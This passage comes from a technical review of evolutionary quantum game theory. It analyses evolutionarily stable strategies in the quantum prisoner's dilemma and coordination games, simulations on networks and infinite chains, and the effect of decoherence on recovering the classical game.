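In the first, the mutants have only moves of the form U(θ, 0). Such a mutant earns sin²(θ/2) against a defector, who earns 1 against another defector, so it cannot invade. In the second, the mutants have the two-angle moves U(θ, φ) and earn

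5 sin²φ cos²(θ/2) + sin²(θ/2)

against a defector. This exceeds 1 when sin²φ > 1/5, or φ > 0.464, for any θ below π. The number 0.464 is also the value of γ at which Q begins to beat D, and the reason is the same. A two-angle move contains Q with weight cos²(θ/2) sin²φ, and Q's payoff against D at partial entanglement is 5 sin²γ. Putting the two together, the mutant invades when sin²φ sin²γ > 1/5. A mutant needs enough of the Q phase in its move as well as enough entanglement.

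In the third case, Q has taken over the population. Every other two-angle move earns less than 3 against it, so Q is an ESS. Iqbal and Toor admitted that giving the mutants richer moves than the residents "may seem non-judicious", and observed that the mutants' advantage disappears once most of the population has the same moves.

It disappears only because they allowed no further mutants with richer moves. By the logic of their second case, a population of Q players should next face a mutant that plays E, which earns 5 against Q, while Q players earn 3 against each other. *Entanglement gives rise to Pareto optimality in the generalised quantum Hawk-Dove Game* (2014) has the same gap. It derived a threshold of entanglement above which every game of the hawk–dove type has an efficient ESS, and said that it did so by restricting the players' moves. In hawk–dove, as in the prisoner's dilemma,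 E earns T against Q, which is more than the R that Q players earn against each other.

Iqbal and Toor also tried Marinatto and Weber's scheme. Let m be the probability of measuring DD when nobody flips. If m lies between 1/3 and 2/3, neither always keeping nor always flipping is stable, and players in the stable population keep with probability 3m − 1. When γ = π/2, m is 1/2, so players keep or flip with equal probability and each receives an average payoff of 2.25.

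### Adding E

The card version of the game makes it easier to see what E does to a population. C and D players carry a white label, Q and E players a black one, and the referee reverses both moves with probability sin²γ when the labels differ. In the donation game, a player's payoff is b times the chance that the partner's reading is C, minus c times the chance that the player's own reading is C. The partner's reading depends on the player's label but not on the player's move, so two players with the same label receive equal benefits and differ only in their costs.

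If a share B of the population carries black labels, a white player's move is reversed with probability B sin²γ, and D saves c(1 − 2B sin²γ) compared with C. Among black players, E saves c(1 − 2(1 − B) sin²γ) compared with Q. If sin²γ is below 1/2, D therefore has an advantage over C, and E over Q, in any population. Q succeeded against D because of its black label, and E has the same label but defects.

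With b = 3, c = 1 and sin²γ = 1/2, the payoffs are:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays Q | Other plays E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

An E player in a population of Q players gets 3, while the residents get 2. E's payoff exceeds Q's by 1 in any mix of the two, so E replaces Q as fast as ordinary defectors replace ordinary cooperators, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 0. D can in turn invade a population of E players. A D player who meets an E player gets 1, because the reversal makes both of them cooperate half the time. In a mix of D and E, each type's payoff equals the other's share of the population, so the rarer type always does better and the population settles at half D and half E.

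This half-and-half population is an ESS of the four-move game for every γ strictly between 0 and π/2, for two reasons. First, C and Q each earn c cos²γ less than the residents, which in the example means 0 instead of 0.5. Second, a mutant group containing only D and E, but in other proportions, earns as much as the residents against residents but less than the residents against mutants. This is because two players of the same type earn nothing from each other, and such meetings are more common in a group with unequal shares.

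The mean payoff is ½(b − c) sin²γ, because half of all meetings are between D and E and each of these ends in mutual cooperation with probability sin²γ. In the example, the mean payoff is 0.5, compared with 2 under full cooperation, and a quarter of all acts are cooperative.

The condition b/c > cot²γ no longer applies. For any b above c, the stable population is half D and half E, and its share of cooperative acts, sin²γ/2, depends only on γ. If people cooperate more when the benefit is larger, a modeller would have to drop either this version of the game or the assumption that γ is fixed.

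The mix of D and E loses its stability at both ends of the range of γ. At γ = 0, D and E earn the same against every strategy, so selection favours no particular proportion of them. At γ = π/2, C and Q earn as much against the residents as the residents earn against each other. Cooperators can then invade, because a cooperative mutant earns 2 from another cooperator while the residents average only 1 from cooperators.

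With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, C and Q catch up earlier, at sin²γ = 2/3.

### Allowing every operation

Mutants need not stop at four moves. Any one-qubit operation can be written as

U = wC + xE + yD + zQ

with real numbers w, x, y and z whose squares add up to 1. Du and colleagues used this form to calculate payoffs, and it shows why no exotic operation can beat the mix of D and E.

Suppose the opponent plays D. The C and Q parts of U then lead only to the results CD and DC, and the D and E parts only to CC and DD, so the two pairs cannot interfere with each other. Within each pair, both parts contribute to the same result only at CD, where C contributes −w and Q contributes −iz cos γ, and at DD, where D contributes y and E contributes −ix cos γ. In each case one contribution is real and the other imaginary, so the squared modulus of their sum is the sum of their squared moduli. The probability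 of DD, for example, is y² + x² cos²γ.

With no interference left, the payoff of U against D is

w² π(C | D) + x² π(E | D) + y² π(D | D) + z² π(Q | D)

where π(A | D) is the payoff of A against D. The same calculation works against E. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the half-and-half mix of D and E remains a Nash equilibrium when players may use every operation.

The mix is no longer an ESS, however, because the move F = (D + E)/√2 can invade it. Like D and E, F turns C into D, with a phase halfway between theirs. Against the mix, F earns the average of D's payoff and E's, which is what the residents earn. But when two F players meet, both moves are measured as C with probability sin²γ, so each player earns (b − c) sin²γ, twice the residents' average. The residents earn only half as much against F. F therefore ties with the residents on the first ESS condition, beats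 them on the second, and spreads.

What happens next depends on γ. Against F, any operation earns a weighted average of four payoffs, which for the donation game are:

- (b − c) sin²γ for F itself
- b sin²γ − c cos²γ for (C − Q)/√2
- 0 for (D − E)/√2
- −c for (C + Q)/√2

F is the best of these when sin²γ < 1/2. At sin²γ = 0.4 with b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 0.8, 0.6, 0 and −1. Every mutant does strictly worse against F than F does, so F is an ESS even against the full set of operations. So is its mirror image, (D − E)/√2. The limit of 1/2 fits the general result of Du and colleagues, who found infinitely many equilibria in definite moves below some level of entanglement and none above it.

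At sin²γ = 0.4, a modeller who changes nothing but the list of permitted moves gets these results:

| Permitted moves | Stable population | Cooperative acts | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | all D | 0% | 0 |
| C, D, Q | all Q | 100% | 2 |
| C, D, Q, E | half D, half E | 20% | 0.4 |
| Every one-qubit operation | all F | 40% | 0.8 |

### Stability in a coordination game

The prisoner's dilemma mixes the question of whether an equilibrium exists with the question of whether it is stable. Several papers have separated the two by looking for an equilibrium that exists with or without entanglement but is an ESS only with it.

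Iqbal and Toor, in *Darwinism in quantum systems?*, found such cases in Marinatto and Weber's scheme. The example from the Stanford Encyclopedia is one of them: two S₁ players earn 2 each, players in any other pairing earn 1 each, and a population of S₂ players is at an equilibrium that S₁ mutants can invade. In the quantum version, the qubits start in a superposition of S₂S₂ and S₁S₁, with probability m of being measured as S₁S₁, and residents leave their qubits alone. A resident now earns 1 + m against another resident, while a mutant who flips still earns 1, so the residents' strategy is an ESS for every m above zero.

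Marinatto and Weber's scheme works like a lottery between the ordinary game and the same game with the labels swapped, so a referee with a biased coin could do the same thing. The residents are stable because the referee sometimes gives them payoffs as if they were S₁ players.

Iqbal and Toor also found that entanglement of this type cannot change the stability of a mixed strategy in a symmetric game with two players, but can with three. With two players, a mixed equilibrium is stable when T + S exceeds R + P. Exchanging the labels swaps T with S and R with P, which leaves both sums unchanged, so a lottery between the original and relabelled games shifts the equilibrium but does not affect its stability.

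*Quantum Games and the Relationships between Quantum Mechanics and Game Theory* (2008) reviews further examples, including a modified rock–scissors–paper game in which a mixed equilibrium resists mutants in the quantum version. It also reports that quantising a game can make an attracting rest point of the replicator dynamics evolutionarily stable, or remove that stability.

Iqbal found a mixed strategy in the EWL scheme that γ does make stable, and in July 2026 Iqbal and Abbott worked out when this result holds. The game is pure coordination. Each player gets 1 if both choose the same option and 0 otherwise, though any two payoffs will do as long as the one for agreeing is higher. Each option is an ESS when everybody chooses it. Tossing a fair coin is a third equilibrium, because every strategy gets 1/2 on average against a coin-tosser. It is not an ESS, since two mutants who both favour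 the same option agree more than half the time.

With the two-angle moves, both players' payoff is the probability that their readings agree:

½[1 + cos θ_A cos θ_B + sin γ sin(φ_A + φ_B) sin θ_A sin θ_B]

The quantum counterpart of the coin toss is the move U(π/2, π/4). Two players who use it earn ½(1 + sin γ), and a mutant U(θ, φ) who meets one earns

½[1 + sin γ sin θ sin(φ + π/4)]

The product of the two sines that contain θ and φ is 1 only when θ = π/2 and φ = π/4, which is the resident's move. Any mutant that plays a different move earns strictly less, so the resident's move is an ESS for every γ above 0. Q in the prisoner's dilemma needs a minimum amount of entanglement to be one.

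### When different moves earn the same

The result fails when players may use all one-qubit operations, this time because some strategies earn equal payoffs rather than because a better reply exists. The EWL referee can reverse both readings or neither. Reversing both turns CC into DD and CD into DC, which never changes whether the players agree. In this game C and Q therefore earn the same against every opponent, and so do D and E.

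Iqbal and Abbott showed that the same is true of every operation. The full set of operations has a third angle, α, which sets the phase of the part that turns C into D, and payoffs depend only on the difference φ − α. Increasing both angles by the same amount gives a physically different move with identical payoffs, so each move has a circle of duplicates.

Because of these duplicates, the move U(π/2, π/4) is still a Nash equilibrium in the full set but not an ESS, and no other move is an ESS either. Iqbal and Abbott extended this result to random strategies, because each one has the same payoffs as a different random strategy. The full game therefore has no ESS for any value of γ.

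They then treated all moves on one circle as a single strategy. The merged strategies correspond to the points of a sphere, with θ measured from the pole and φ − α as longitude. If δ is the angle between a mutant's point and the resident's, the mutant earns ½(1 + sin γ cos δ) against the resident. This payoff is largest when δ = 0, so the resident is again an ESS for every γ above 0.

Merging duplicate strategies is appropriate if payoffs are the only thing that affects fitness. Under the replicator equation, the total share of a circle of duplicates then changes exactly as a single strategy's share would, while the proportions within the circle stay constant. Merging is inappropriate if the duplicates differ in their costs or their sensitivity to noise, or if the population also plays another game in which they behave differently. Iqbal and Abbott add that the choice matters less than it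 seems, because even in the unmerged game the circle as a whole resists every mutant from outside it, and only the relative frequencies within it can drift.

### How strong the stability is

For the merged game, Iqbal and Abbott also calculated an invasion barrier, the share of the population below which any mutant group shrinks. The barrier is (sin γ)/2, which is a half at full entanglement, a quarter at γ = π/6 and 5% at γ = 0.1.

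Only mutants whose moves are close to the resident's can come near this limit. Against mutants that play C, the barrier is higher, at sin γ/(1 + sin γ), which is a third of the population at γ = π/6. Both barriers shrink smoothly to zero as γ does. The resident is "an ESS for every γ above 0", but when γ is small, a modest burst of migrants would be enough to overturn the population.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a population will reach this equilibrium. If all individuals shift slightly towards C or towards D, rare players of the original move cannot invade and pull the population back. Populations in which everybody plays C, or everybody plays D, are still stable in the merged game. Each player in them receives 1, which for every γ below π/2 is more than the ½(1 + sin γ) received at the equilibrium that entanglement stabilises.

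The equilibrium is also fragile when the payoffs change. If a player gets a small bonus ε whenever the partner's reading is D, the game is still one of coordination, and the fair coin toss is still an equilibrium of the ordinary version. But the bonus depends on individual readings, not just on agreement, so the former duplicates no longer earn the same payoff.

At γ = π/4, a player who uses the resident's move makes the partner read D with probability 0.802. One of the former duplicates raises this to 0.806 without reducing the chance of agreement, and so earns about 0.004ε more. The resident's move is then not even a Nash equilibrium, however small ε is. But the selection against it is extremely weak. With ε = 0.1, the mutant gains about 0.0004 on a payoff of 0.93, which would have little effect in a population of moderate size.

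The duplicates exist only because both kinds of agreement give the same payoff, and so do both kinds of disagreement. A prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition, since R differs from P and T differs from S, so the theorem that no ESS exists does not carry over to it. In the donation game, the move F above is an ESS against every one-qubit operation when only operations that differ by an overall sign are treated as the same, as is usual.

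## Adding networks and very large populations

Real individuals mostly deal with a few neighbours, so several groups have put the quantum game on networks, and others have studied an infinite row of players. Most report an abrupt switch from D to Q at some critical γ. The two-player payoff table already predicts a switch, so it is useful to compare the reported γ with the γ that the table gives without a network.

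### How a simulation runs

A network consists of nodes, which stand for players, and links between the pairs who play each other. Li and Yong (2016), in *Dynamics, morphogenesis and convergence of evolutionary quantum Prisoner's Dilemma games on networks*, use a typical procedure:

1. Each node starts with C, D or Q, chosen at random with equal probability.
2. Each node plays one game with every neighbour, making the same move against all of them, and adds up its payoffs.
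3. Each node picks one neighbour at random and compares totals. If its own total is Pᵢ and the neighbour's is Pⱼ, it copies the neighbour's move with probability 1/(1 + exp[−(Pⱼ − Pᵢ)/K]).
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for thousands of rounds.

K sets how noisy the copying is. At Li and Yong's value of 0.04, a node has a 92% chance of copying a neighbour whose payoff is 0.1 higher than its own and an 8% chance of copying one whose payoff is 0.1 lower.

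The program contains only the payoff table for C, D and Q, not qubits. An experimenter would need about 20,000 entangled pairs per round and a referee for every link to play the game physically on a grid of 100 × 100 players. Li and Yong acknowledge that preparing such a system with a chosen γ is a challenge for physics.

The study used four kinds of network, each with about 10,000 nodes. On a grid, every player has four neighbours. A small-world network is a similar lattice with a few links, here 1%, redirected at random. In a random graph, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. A scale-free network grows by adding nodes that are more likely to link to well-connected ones, so a few hubs end up with many neighbours.

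### The switch from D to Q

Li and Yong set R = 1, T = 1 + r, P = 0 and S = −r. This is a donation game with cost r and benefit 1 + r, so the two thresholds of the two-player game coincide, at

sin²γ = r/(1 + 2r)

For r = 0.5 this is 1/4, or γ ≈ 0.524. They ran the simulations for 10,000 rounds and recorded the lowest share that each move reached in the second half of any run. On the grid, the population switched from all D to all Q at these values:

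| r | γ from the two-player table | γ reported for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.491 | 5π/32 ≈ 0.491 |
| 0.6 | 0.549 | 3π/16 ≈ 0.589 |
| 0.8 | 0.588 | 3π/16 ≈ 0.589 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 13π/64 ≈ 0.638 |

The agreement is within the precision of the readings. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and Yong report that Q fills the grid above π/8 for r = 0.4 and above 5π/32 for r = 0.6, about 0.1 lower in each case. Small-world networks gave almost the same switch points as the grid, and random graphs gave slightly lower ones.

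For r = 0.6 they also recorded how the grid changed over time. C had almost vanished after five rounds at every γ they tried. By round 100, D filled the whole grid when γ was five degrees below the predicted threshold, and Q filled it when γ was five degrees above. At the threshold, both survived in small patches.

A rearrangement of the payoff table explains why the network makes so little difference. When Q meets D, entanglement has the same effect as a rule that makes the defector pay the Q player compensation of (T − S) sin²γ. With Li and Yong's payoffs the compensation is (1 + 2r) sin²γ, and a population of D and Q players is in an ordinary donation game with

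- cost r − (1 + 2r) sin²γ
- benefit 1 + r − (1 + 2r) sin²γ

The cost reaches zero at the threshold. Above it, a player gains by choosing Q whatever the neighbours do, so there is no dilemma left to resolve through the network.

In the simulation, D took over on a grid at r = 0.6 and five degrees below the threshold, although Q should spread there by the rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours. The benefit is 1.16 and the remaining cost is 0.16, a ratio of about seven, while each player on the grid has four neighbours. The rule comes from models in which all of an individual's neighbours compete to replace it. When each player instead compares totals with just one neighbour, the clusters on a grid give Q very little help.

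### Where the network does matter

Networks have more influence when the payoffs are those of the "weak" dilemma, R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, where cooperators and defectors both get 0 against a defector. Li and Yong's *Entanglement Guarantees Emergence of Cooperation in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma Games on Networks* began the series of studies in 2014 with this version. It used a slightly different copying rule, under which a node copies only neighbours who have earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference.

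In the weak game the two thresholds are far apart. Q does better than D against a defector as soon as γ is above zero, but a population of Q players resists defectors only when sin²γ > (b − 1)/b. Between these thresholds, the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture in which the share of Q is b sin²γ/(b − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as γ increases. Li and Yong found the same pattern on random graphs with 10,000 nodes and an average of eight neighbours. The share of Q rose with γ and came close to 100% near the upper threshold. It did so from γ ≈ 0.589 for b = 1.5 and from γ ≈ 0.785 for b = 2.1, compared with thresholds of 0.615 and 0.809 in the table.

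The mixture did depend on the network. At γ = π/7, the replicator equation predicts that defectors outnumber Q players once b exceeds about 1.6. In the simulation with eight neighbours, this happened only above b = 1.8, and with four neighbours it did not happen up to b = 2. Having fewer neighbours helped Q players, as it helps ordinary cooperators.

Li and Yong went further and claimed that Q would take over almost every node of any network above the upper threshold. Scale-free networks are a counterexample. In *Emergence of Super Cooperation of Prisoner's Dilemma Games on Scale-Free Networks* (Li and Yong, 2015), with b = 2 and an average of eight links per node, the share of Q levelled off at around 80% even at full entanglement, and many of the remaining players used C.

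In *A novel framework of classical and quantum prisoner's dilemma games* (2016), Deng, Zhang and colleagues found the same result on networks of 5,000 nodes and presented it as a correction to the 2014 claim. At γ = π/2 and b = 2, 81% of players used Q and defectors had almost disappeared, but C players had not. At full entanglement, C and Q players get 0 from each other and 1 from players using the same move, so each move does well where it is already common. A hub that plays C among C neighbours earns a high total, so its neighbours keep copying it. When Li and Yong divided each node's total by its number of neighbours, hubs lost this advantage and C died out.

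Scale-free networks can also move the switch point. With the payoffs 1 + r, 1, 0, −r and r = 0.8, Li and Yong found a switch just below γ = 0.589 for networks with an average of eight links, close to the 0.588 predicted in the table. With four links, the switch came at about 0.49. Q therefore took over while it still had a cost of about 0.22 per game, so the network helped it spread. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the success of Q does not depend on network structure.

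Those figures are averages over many runs, and Q can do much worse in some periods even when its average share is close to 100%. In the 2016 study, Li and Yong recorded the lowest share instead, and Q did not reliably take over on scale-free networks with four links at any γ.

Deng and colleagues also asked whether a quantum game can encourage cooperation in an ordinary one. They used two scale-free networks, one whose players could choose only C or D and one whose players could also choose Q, and paired each node in the first with a node in the second. A player's success depended on its own payoff and its partner's, with a coupling factor between 0 and 1 setting how much the partner's counted. They suggested that the two layers might represent people's physical contacts and their online network.

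Raising γ in the quantum layer had almost no effect on cooperation in the ordinary layer. Stronger coupling reduced cooperation in the ordinary layer. At full entanglement and b = 2, it also raised the share of Q in the quantum layer from 81% to 89%. So in this model entanglement benefits only the players who have the extra move.

### A general theory of the switch

Yong, Yung and colleagues (2016), in *Emergence of Network Bifurcation Triggered by Entanglement*, tried to derive the switch from a general mathematical mechanism. The journal *Quantum* published the paper in 2019. A bifurcation is a sudden change in a system's stable state as one of its parameters changes smoothly. Their equation has the form

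dρᵢ/dt = ρᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ρⱼ

where ρᵢ is the share of the population using move i, and Aᵢⱼ is the net rate at which players change from j to i. Because one move's gain is another's loss, Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ. The same kind of equation describes predators and prey, and waves in plasmas. To get it from the network model they used a mean-field approximation, which replaces each player's actual neighbours with the population average. The theory therefore describes a well-mixed population.

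It gives the two thresholds of the two-player game. They merge when T − P = R − S, as Du and colleagues had found for two players. For payoffs 1 + r, 1, 0, −r, the boundary between D and Q is r = sin²γ/(1 − 2 sin²γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches π/4. Above π/4, Q wins however large r is. Simulations on a grid, a small-world network and a random graph closely followed this curve.

Yong and colleagues go further, arguing that, except at special points, the only resting states are those in which the whole population uses one move, and that exactly one of these is stable. Their proof assumes that if A₁₂ρ₂ and A₁₃ρ₃ sum to zero, each must be zero. But terms of opposite sign can cancel, and the rates A₁₂ and A₁₃ can themselves be zero, because they depend on payoffs that change with the population.

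The theorem holds for the payoffs that Yong and colleagues simulated, where the difference between Q's and D's payoffs is the same in any mixture of the two. It does not hold for prisoner's dilemmas in general. With the standard payoffs, for example, a half-and-half mixture of D and Q is stable at sin²γ = 0.3.

They add that the same mechanism could operate in other systems "with or without entanglement". In their model, raising the compensation that Q players receive from defectors would cause an identical bifurcation.

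### Infinitely many players in a row

Physicists often study very large systems with the Ising model, which earlier supplied an entangling gate for two qubits. Its simplest form, which can be solved exactly, is an endless chain of spins, each pointing up or down and interacting with its two nearest neighbours. In *Agent-based Modelling of Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma*, Benjamin and Tah (2024) let each spin stand for a player and its direction for one of two moves. Entanglement links only neighbouring players.

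Their method, Nash equilibrium mapping, converts the payoff table into the two quantities that define the chain: a coupling that rewards neighbours for matching each other and a field that pulls every spin in the same direction. Noise in the players' choices takes the place of temperature. The game lasts one round, so players do not copy each other and the population does not evolve.

Benjamin and Tah describe the outcome with five indicators borrowed from the physics of magnets:

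- game magnetization, the number of players using one move minus the number using the other
- entanglement susceptibility, the rate at which magnetization changes with γ
- correlation, how closely the moves of two players at different places in the chain match
- the average payoff per player
- payoff capacity, the change in the average payoff per unit of noise

They calculated these from the exact solution and by simulating individual agents, and the results matched. Both methods use the same chain, so the match confirms the calculations but does not test the model's assumptions.

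All five indicators showed abrupt switches from D to Q at one value of γ and back to D at a higher one. Benjamin and Tah used donation payoffs. With b = 3 and c = 1, the switch to Q comes at the two-player threshold, γ ≈ 0.524. Because the payoffs depend on γ only through sin²γ, the return to D can come only at π − 0.524 ≈ 2.618, outside the usual range of 0 to π/2. Entanglement, measured by sin γ, weakens again beyond π/2, so the return to D is the same threshold crossed in the opposite direction and does not show that too much entanglement harms cooperation.

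The chain also has no effect in this game. Q's lead over D is L = (b + c) sin²γ − c against either type of neighbour, so players have no reason to match each other and the coupling is zero. Each player independently chooses Q with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L/K)), where K is the noise. At sin²γ = 0.26, L is 0.04, and the probability of Q is 98% when K = 0.01, 60% when K = 0.1 and 51% when K = 1. Benjamin and Tah describe the transitions as occurring regardless of noise. The majority does change at the same value of γ whatever the noise, but the change is a sudden jump only when there is no noise.

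Sarkar and Benjamin's *Quantum Nash equilibrium in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) found that at maximal entanglement most players choose Q over D whatever the payoffs, in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. The two-player table gives the same result, because at γ = π/2, Q dominates D whenever T > P and R > S, which holds in both games.

### The moves these models leave out

Li and Yong, Yong and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues allow only C, D and Q in their quantum games, and Benjamin and Tah's mapping handles two moves at a time. None of these models includes E. At every γ, the game between E and Q is the original dilemma, with E as defection and Q as cooperation. Li and Yong report that ordinary cooperation fails to emerge in the full dilemma on grids, small-world networks and random graphs, so E should displace Q on those networks too, however strong the entanglement.

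Ramón Alonso-Sanz's *A quantum prisoner's dilemma cellular automaton with probabilistic updating* (2016) studied the repeated dilemma on a cellular automaton, a grid on which all players interact locally and update simultaneously. The study varied γ, compared the two-angle set of moves with the full three-angle set, and included "unfair" contests, where one side has quantum moves and the other has only ordinary ones.

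When players can use all three angles, the two-player game has no equilibrium in definite moves above a certain γ, so a grid of such players has no obvious move to settle on. In *A quantum Samaritan's dilemma cellular automaton*, Alonso-Sanz and Situ (2017) used the same kind of grid, with quantum noise added, for a game between a charity that may give aid and a beneficiary who may work or loaf.

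Li and Yong summarise older experiments with other quantum moves, which gave less uniform results. In one, where players had either Q or the Hadamard operation, quantum moves spread most easily on a grid. On a scale-free network they spread only if a hub used one or if many players did from the start. In a study of three-player games, defection sometimes did as well as a quantum move. Li and Yong's own simulations always begin with about a third of the population playing Q, so they do not test whether a few Q mutants could establish themselves.

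### What the authors take entanglement to be

In 2014 Li and Yong called the degree of entanglement "a metaphor for the relationship between players". They noted that ordinary devices can play their game, and used such devices for all their simulations. *Entanglement plays an important role in evolutionary generalized prisoner's dilemma game*, by Yong, Sun and Li, also calls it a metaphor. In 2015 Li and Yong let γ represent a mixture of friendship, kinship, trust, fear of future punishment and other ties, and gave relations between China and the United States as an example. They concluded that entanglement is "a new rule for cooperation", alongside Nowak's five, but also asked whether it is a well-defined measure of relationships.

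The bifurcation paper, which Li and Yong wrote with three physicists, uses the same payoffs and the same three moves, but in it γ is "microscopic quantum entanglement". The players receive entangled pairs and send their choices to a quantum machine. Deng and colleagues describe entanglement as an underlying connection among individuals, and Benjamin and Tah treat the players themselves as qubits. The equations are the same under each interpretation, so a simulation that fits one fits the others equally well.

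It is hard to treat γ as a mixture of the ties on Li and Yong's list, because those ties affect payoffs in different ways. Fear of punishment makes defection less attractive without giving the other player anything, whereas γ transfers part of the defector's payoff to the Q player. For kinship, the γ that matches a given relatedness changes with b and c.

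## Checking the classical limit

Whatever γ stands for, a quantum model should have some setting at which it gives back the ordinary dilemma. Otherwise nobody can tell which of its predictions come from the quantum part. Authors have used at least four such settings: removing the entanglement, keeping it but allowing only ordinary moves, adding noise that destroys the phase relations, and adding similar noise to an equation for the whole population. People call all four classical, but noise inside the game usually produces a different game. (The infinite number of players that Benjamin and Tah considered is a limit of another kind, because γ can still take any value.)

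### No entanglement

At γ = 0 the gate J and its inverse do nothing. Each player acts on a separate qubit, and, as Eisert and colleagues noted, the probabilities factorise for every pair of moves. The chance of CD, for example, is the chance that Alice's qubit reads C times the chance that Bob's reads D. An operation wC + xE + yD + zQ gives C with probability w² + z², so it works like a biased coin. Q is then equivalent to C, and E to D.

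The dynamics therefore reduce to the replicator equation for the ordinary dilemma, with x now the combined share of C and Q players. A population that starts with 49.5% C, 49.5% Q and 1% defectors has about 5% cooperators left at time 5, still divided equally between C and Q. This result is useful for testing a program. If Q systematically does better or worse than C at γ = 0, the payoff table contains an error.

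The starting state also matters. Thomas and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Birth and Death of Entanglement in Hamiltonian-Driven Quantum Games under Decoherence*, ran their spin-based game from all four starting states. If the qubits start in CD without entanglement, Bob defects by leaving his qubit alone and cooperates by flipping it. The dilemma is the same, and both players still defect in equilibrium and get 1 each. But a program that treats every untouched qubit as cooperation would count half the players as cooperators.

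### Entanglement with only ordinary moves

If players can use only the phase-free moves U(θ, 0), the two gates cancel at every value of γ. Eisert and colleagues called this design a correspondence principle. A simulation with only C and D should therefore give the same output whatever the value of γ. Passing this test shows that the modeller has set up the gates correctly, but it provides no information about γ. For the same reason, nobody could estimate γ from a population in which everybody plays C or D.

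The schemes of Marinatto and Weber and of Thomas and Balakrishnan pass the first test but fail this one, because they change the payoffs of C and D themselves. At a setting of π/4, a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 in the EWL scheme, 0.73 in Marinatto and Weber's, and 2.5 in Thomas and Balakrishnan's.

The EWL scheme keeps C and D ordinary only if nothing disturbs the qubits between the two gates.

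### Noise that destroys the phase relations

Contact with the surroundings tends to randomise the phase between the CC and DD parts of the entangled state. Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum games with decoherence* adds this noise, called dephasing, to the EWL scheme just before and just after the players move. Each time, the environment measures each qubit with probability p, which has the same average effect as giving the D amplitude a random phase shift.

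Take full entanglement and p = 1, which is complete dephasing:

1. The gate J produces (|CC⟩ + i|DD⟩)/√2. The noise leaves the qubits in CC half the time and in DD half the time, with no phase relation between the two.
2. The players move. If both play C or both play D, the qubits are still in CC or DD with equal probability. If only one defects, they are in CD or DC with equal probability. The second round of noise changes nothing.
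3. The inverse gate turns |CC⟩ into (|CC⟩ − i|DD⟩)/√2 and |DD⟩ into (|DD⟩ − i|CC⟩)/√2, and mixes CD and DC in the same proportions.

The referee therefore reads CC or DD with equal probability if the moves match, and CD or DC with equal probability if they differ. Each player gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2 in the first case and (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 in the second:

| | Other plays C or Q | Other plays D or E |
|---|---|---|
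| C or Q | 2 | 2.5 |
| D or E | 2.5 | 2 |

This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's move. An evolving population settles at half cooperators and half defectors, with an average payoff of 2.25. Flitney and Abbott noted that the result is "not equivalent to the original classical game". In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, all combinations of moves pay 1, so selection favours neither move.

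Dephasing removes the phases but leaves the randomness that the gate has introduced. Marinatto and Weber's scheme also gives the table above at γ = π/2.

### Partial dephasing

The card version of the game extends easily to weaker noise. Let κ be the fraction of the interference that survives, which is (1 − p)⁴ in Flitney and Abbott's model, since there are two qubits and two rounds of noise. The referee then reverses both moves with probability

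- ½ sin²γ (1 − κ) if the labels match
- ½ sin²γ (1 + κ) if they differ

Without noise (κ = 1), these probabilities are 0 and sin²γ, as before. With complete dephasing, both are ½ sin²γ, so the labels no longer matter.

At full entanglement and with the standard payoffs, noise affects a population of Q players as follows:

| p | κ | Q against Q | D against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 2.66 | 0.86 |
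| 0.25 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.06 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

Mutual Q stops being an equilibrium when κ falls below 1/7, at p ≈ 0.385. At lower entanglement it fails sooner, because mutual Q requires

sin²γ ≥ 4/(3 + 7κ)

This threshold is the usual 2/5 without noise and rises to 0.53 at p = 0.1. The threshold at which Q can invade defectors, 2/(3 + 7κ), rises in the same proportion.

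When entanglement is weak, complete dephasing still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. At sin²γ = 1/2, the payoffs T, R, P and S become 3.75, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.25, and defection still dominates. Above sin²γ = 2/3, defection no longer dominates.

Flitney and Abbott also asked how noise affects the advantage of a quantum player over one limited to ordinary moves. At full entanglement, the quantum player's payoff in the dilemma is 2.25 + 0.75κ, which falls from 3 to 2.25 as the noise grows. The advantage disappears only at p = 1, when the opponent also gets 2.25. Both players then get more than twice the payoff from mutual defection.

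### When noise does restore the ordinary result

*Quantum Nash Equilibria and Quantum Computing* (2007) gives the common view that decoherence generally turns the quantum equilibrium into the classical one, though not uniformly. Its main example is a minority game in which four players each choose one of two options, and a player wins if no one else chooses the same one. *Multiplayer quantum Minority game with decoherence* found that the equilibrium payoff returned to its classical value under several kinds of noise. Classical players choose at random, and each wins with probability 1/8.

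Meyer's coin game behaves in the same way. Flitney and Abbott calculated that the quantum player wins with probability 1 − p/2, so complete decoherence makes the game fair. In both games, the ordinary players were already choosing at random, and strong noise also makes the results random. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both players are certain to defect, and dephasing does not reproduce that outcome.

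Several studies of the dilemma found that noise destroys the cooperative equilibrium. *Prisoners' Dilemma in Presence of Collective Dephasing* (2013) reports that mutual Q is an equilibrium only up to a cut-off time, and that at maximum decoherence one player cooperating while the other defects also becomes an equilibrium. The payoffs of 2 and 2.5 above lead to the same conclusion. In *Quantum version of Prisoners' Dilemma under Interacting Environment* (2021), mutual Q stops being an equilibrium as the qubits interact with their environment.

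In an earlier model by Chen and colleagues, which Flitney and Abbott discuss, payoffs fell but the equilibrium did not change. Both results are possible because the equilibrium depends on the moves allowed. With the full set of operations, the 2013 study found a mixed equilibrium that collective dephasing does not affect. Choosing at random among C, D, Q and E gives an average payoff of 2.25 at every κ, the same as without noise.

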